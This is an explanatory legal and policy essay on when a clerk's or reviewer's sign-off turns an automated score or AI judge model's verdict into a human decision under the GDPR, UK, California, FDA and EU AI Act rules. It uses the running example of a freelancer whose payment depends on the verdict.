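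Claude Code's users approve plans less readily than individual permission requests, rejecting 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are probably requests for a different approach, and users can't tell from a plan what the agent will do later. Still, the billing company could reasonably ask its engineer to approve a plan for the migration at the start and the deletion at the end, and leave the two hundred commands in between to an automated check whose error rate it has measured.

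## When the law treats a score as a decision

Anyone whose loan, job or payment depends on a score may have a legal right to an explanation or an appeal, but often only if the score counts as the decision. Courts and regulators have chosen different tests for when a person's involvement means the score does not count as the decision.

Suppose the billing company hires a freelance programmer, Ines, to rewrite its invoice templates for €4,000. A judge model reads her work and returns "done" or "not done". A finance clerk sees only this verdict and clicks "confirm", and the software then pays Ines or withholds the money accordingly. The clerk could click "overrule" instead, but did so for only 2 of the last 100 verdicts. This is level 5 on the ten-level scale, where a person formally decides.

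The migration itself mostly falls outside these rules, because merging code doesn't directly affect anyone's rights. Withholding Ines's money does.

### A credit score that settled a loan

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The right applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, the decision is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

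*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerns a woman who was refused a loan after the lender received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

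The court disagreed and found that all three conditions were met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble states that a decision may include a "measure", so the court read the word broadly enough to cover a calculated probability that someone will repay. SCHUFA produced that probability automatically, which met the second condition. The third condition, a significant effect on the applicant, depended on how lenders used the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low, so this condition was met too.

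This reasoning applies "solely" to how the score is made, so the court didn't need to know whether anyone at the bank had read the application. A score can still be a decision when a person makes the final choice, if that person draws strongly on the score.

The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. Under the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score had counted only as a "preparatory act" for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not have had to give the applicant that information, and the bank generally couldn't give it because it didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

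As a result, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The result rests on a factual finding about how lenders behave, as the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. That finding has the same weakness as an override rate, because a bank that would have refused most of the same applicants based on its own records can look just like one that never opens its records. The court set no percentage and described no method for telling these banks apart, so it is unclear how much independent judgment a lender would need to show.

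If an outside firm supplied the verdicts on Ines's work, her case would look much like SCHUFA's. But the billing company runs the judge model itself, so it can't blame another organisation for a missing explanation. The question is then whether the clerk's click prevents the company's own decision from being solely automated. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough.

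The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic. By that reasoning, the involvement of a clerk who sees one word and clicks would probably not be enough to take Ines's case outside Article 22.

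### What the person can find out

A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), known as the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment, the CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clear enough for her to understand and challenge the result.

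Handing over a complex formula would not meet this standard. The court suggested that explaining how much different personal data would have changed the outcome might be enough. If the credit agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right.

A judge model's explanation of why Ines's work is "not done" may not satisfy the words "actually applied", because the reason a language model states may not be what produced its verdict. The company could test the reason by changing one thing at a time. For example, if the explanation cites a missing template for French invoices, the company could add one and run the model several more times. If the verdict stayed the same, the explanation would be wrong or incomplete.

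The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour and a critic of the plan, describes the proposal as a move away from a general ban. The proposal would also let companies treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, and this would help the billing company. A Council draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the redesign, according to the digital rights network EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

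None of this is law yet. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The two still have to agree on a text, so the version of Article 22 in the SCHUFA case remains in force.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone.

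The Act doesn't define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's privacy regulator, published draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. As the law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises it, the person must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it, so rubber-stamping does not count. Ines's clerk has the authority but knows nothing about the basis of the verdict. Ministers can specify, with Parliament's approval, which cases do or don't involve a person meaningfully, so a future government could in principle decide that a click is enough.

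Britain has kept a demanding definition of human involvement, but the consequences of not meeting it are milder than in the EU. The Act restricts solely automated decisions mainly where they use sensitive data, such as health records. Otherwise, the company could automate Ines's payment if it had a lawful basis for using her data, told her about the decision, and let her object, contest it and obtain human intervention.

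The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if a person accepted it with one click, or could have intervened but didn't.

In California, the state privacy agency has written rules for technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The second phrase sounds as if it covers heavy reliance on a score. But Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) explains that it means making a decision "without human involvement". To count as involved, the reviewer must:

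1. know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

An earlier draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer relied on above everything else. That provision was close to the SCHUFA test. The agency removed it in 2025, so a California business can rely heavily on a score if its reviewer also does some analysis.

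The clerk in Ines's case fails the second requirement, because the clerk sees only "not done" and has no other information to analyse. The rules apply to significant decisions, including ones about lending, housing, health care, employment and contractors' pay, so they would probably cover Ines's €4,000. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the main duties, which include notice, an explanation and, in many cases, a way to opt out or appeal to a person.

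### Whether a doctor can check the reasons

American regulators ask a related question about medical software, but they ask it to determine whether the software is a medical device. Congress excluded some software that advises doctors from the legal definition of a device, which spares its makers device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the four criteria for that exclusion. The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance on them isn't binding.

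The first two criteria concern the data. Software that analyses medical images remains a device, so the program that read chest X-rays for the radiologists described earlier would not qualify, however easily they could check it. The third criterion requires software to support a professional's judgment without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments meets this criterion, but a specific directive does not. Since January 2026 the FDA has also chosen not to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

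The fourth criterion is the most relevant to advisory metrics. The software must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information.

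Under the guidance, regulation also depends on timing. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may escape device regulation, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people must act urgently and can't consider other information. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is "time critical".

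This test has no legal force over Ines's payment, but the company could still use it. The current screen would fail because it shows the clerk no evidence. A screen with her code, the requirements and the judge model's known error rate might pass, if the clerk had the time and skill to use them. Even then, the test may not be enough, because a reviewer who can check a recommendation may not do so. In the experiment with dermatology physicians, seeing sources that appeared to support a wrong answer made them more likely to accept it.

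### Oversight as a design requirement

The EU's AI Act places duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, including many that evaluate workers or decide who gets credit. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

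A high-risk system stays in that category even when someone oversees it. A judge model that evaluates freelancers' work and determines whether they are paid could well belong there, with or without a clerk overseeing it.

Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk and don't materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by performing only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. The billing company would find it hard to argue that its judge model only prepares the clerk's assessment when the clerk has nothing else to assess. The exemption doesn't cover listed systems that profile people, so a credit agency such as SCHUFA couldn't use it.

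The maker has to assess and document the exemption before selling the system, based on its intended purpose. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, what happened after the sale can matter. If a vendor sold the judge model as a tool for sorting submissions, and the company then let it determine payments, Ines could learn little from the vendor's original description about who refused her money. A user who changes a system's purpose can take on the maker's duties under the Act, but somebody first has to notice the change.

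These duties were due to begin in August 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June to an amendment postponing them. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

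### The same click under each test

| Test | Does the click make this a human decision? | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not | Needs a contract, law or consent that justifies automation, and must explain the decision |
| UK general rule | Probably not | May automate, with safeguards |
| UK intelligence services, if their test applied | Yes | No special duties for automated decisions |
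| California | No, since the clerk analyses nothing | Notice, explanation, and often an opt-out or appeal, by January 2027 |
| FDA, by analogy | Not with this screen | Would have to treat the software as a regulated device |
| AI Act | The click does not settle the system's status | If high-risk, must provide effective oversight from December 2027 |

A bare click fails most of the tests, so their differences are easier to see if the company improves the process. Suppose it gives the clerk Ines's code, the requirements and some training, but the clerk still clicks after three seconds. This might satisfy the FDA's approach, because the clerk could review the basis for the verdict, but it would fail California's test because the clerk didn't actually do so. It would probably fail under the ICO's draft too, since the clerk can override the verdict but never considers it.

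Now suppose the clerk spends 20 minutes on each case and still agrees with 98 of every 100 verdicts, because the judge model is good. That review counts as human involvement in both Britain and California. It should also count in the EU if the company runs the model itself. But if an outside firm supplies the verdict, Ines could cite SCHUFA to argue that the verdict is itself a decision, since the company refuses to pay in nearly every case where the verdict is "not done". The company could answer that agreeing with a verdict after checking it is different from drawing strongly on it. The SCHUFA judgment doesn't settle this.

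The company would have a better answer if the clerk recorded a view of the work before seeing the verdict, but none of these laws requires that.

### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and training or explanations don't reliably help. He also argued that the policies legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm by promising that a person will supervise it, and then blame that person when it fails.

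The evidence for the first criticism is strong, though people do improve on a score when they have relevant information that the score leaves out. The second is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have adopted without the promise of oversight. British recruitment provides some indirect support. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that humans often had no meaningful involvement. The label "decision support" let these employers overlook duties they probably had.

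Whether a poor reviewer is better than none, as defenders of oversight rules can argue, depends on what the company would have done otherwise. Suppose that when staff assessed all freelance work themselves, they wrongly refused 5 payments in 100. The judge model alone would wrongly refuse 10, and a clerk would catch 2 of those, leaving 8. If the company was going to use the model anyway, the clerk prevents two wrongful refusals. If it adopted the model only because the law accepts a clerk as a safeguard, there are three more wrongful refusals than before.

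A better reply is that the laws above do more than require a reviewer. SCHUFA gave a rejected applicant rights against the firm that produced the score, and the British and Californian tests attach duties to decisions in which the reviewer plays no meaningful part. Green's second criticism applies much less to a rule that penalises token oversight than to one that accepts it. It applies most to the weak test for the intelligence services, and it could apply to Article 14 of the AI Act if companies assume that a warning about automation bias is enough to prevent it.

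Green would put the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and that its proposed oversight works, then submit both claims to public review. A private company has no obvious equivalent to public review, but it could meet the rest of the standard. In Ines's case, before treating a clerk's click as a safeguard, the company could plant wrong verdicts among old submissions and check whether its clerks catch them.
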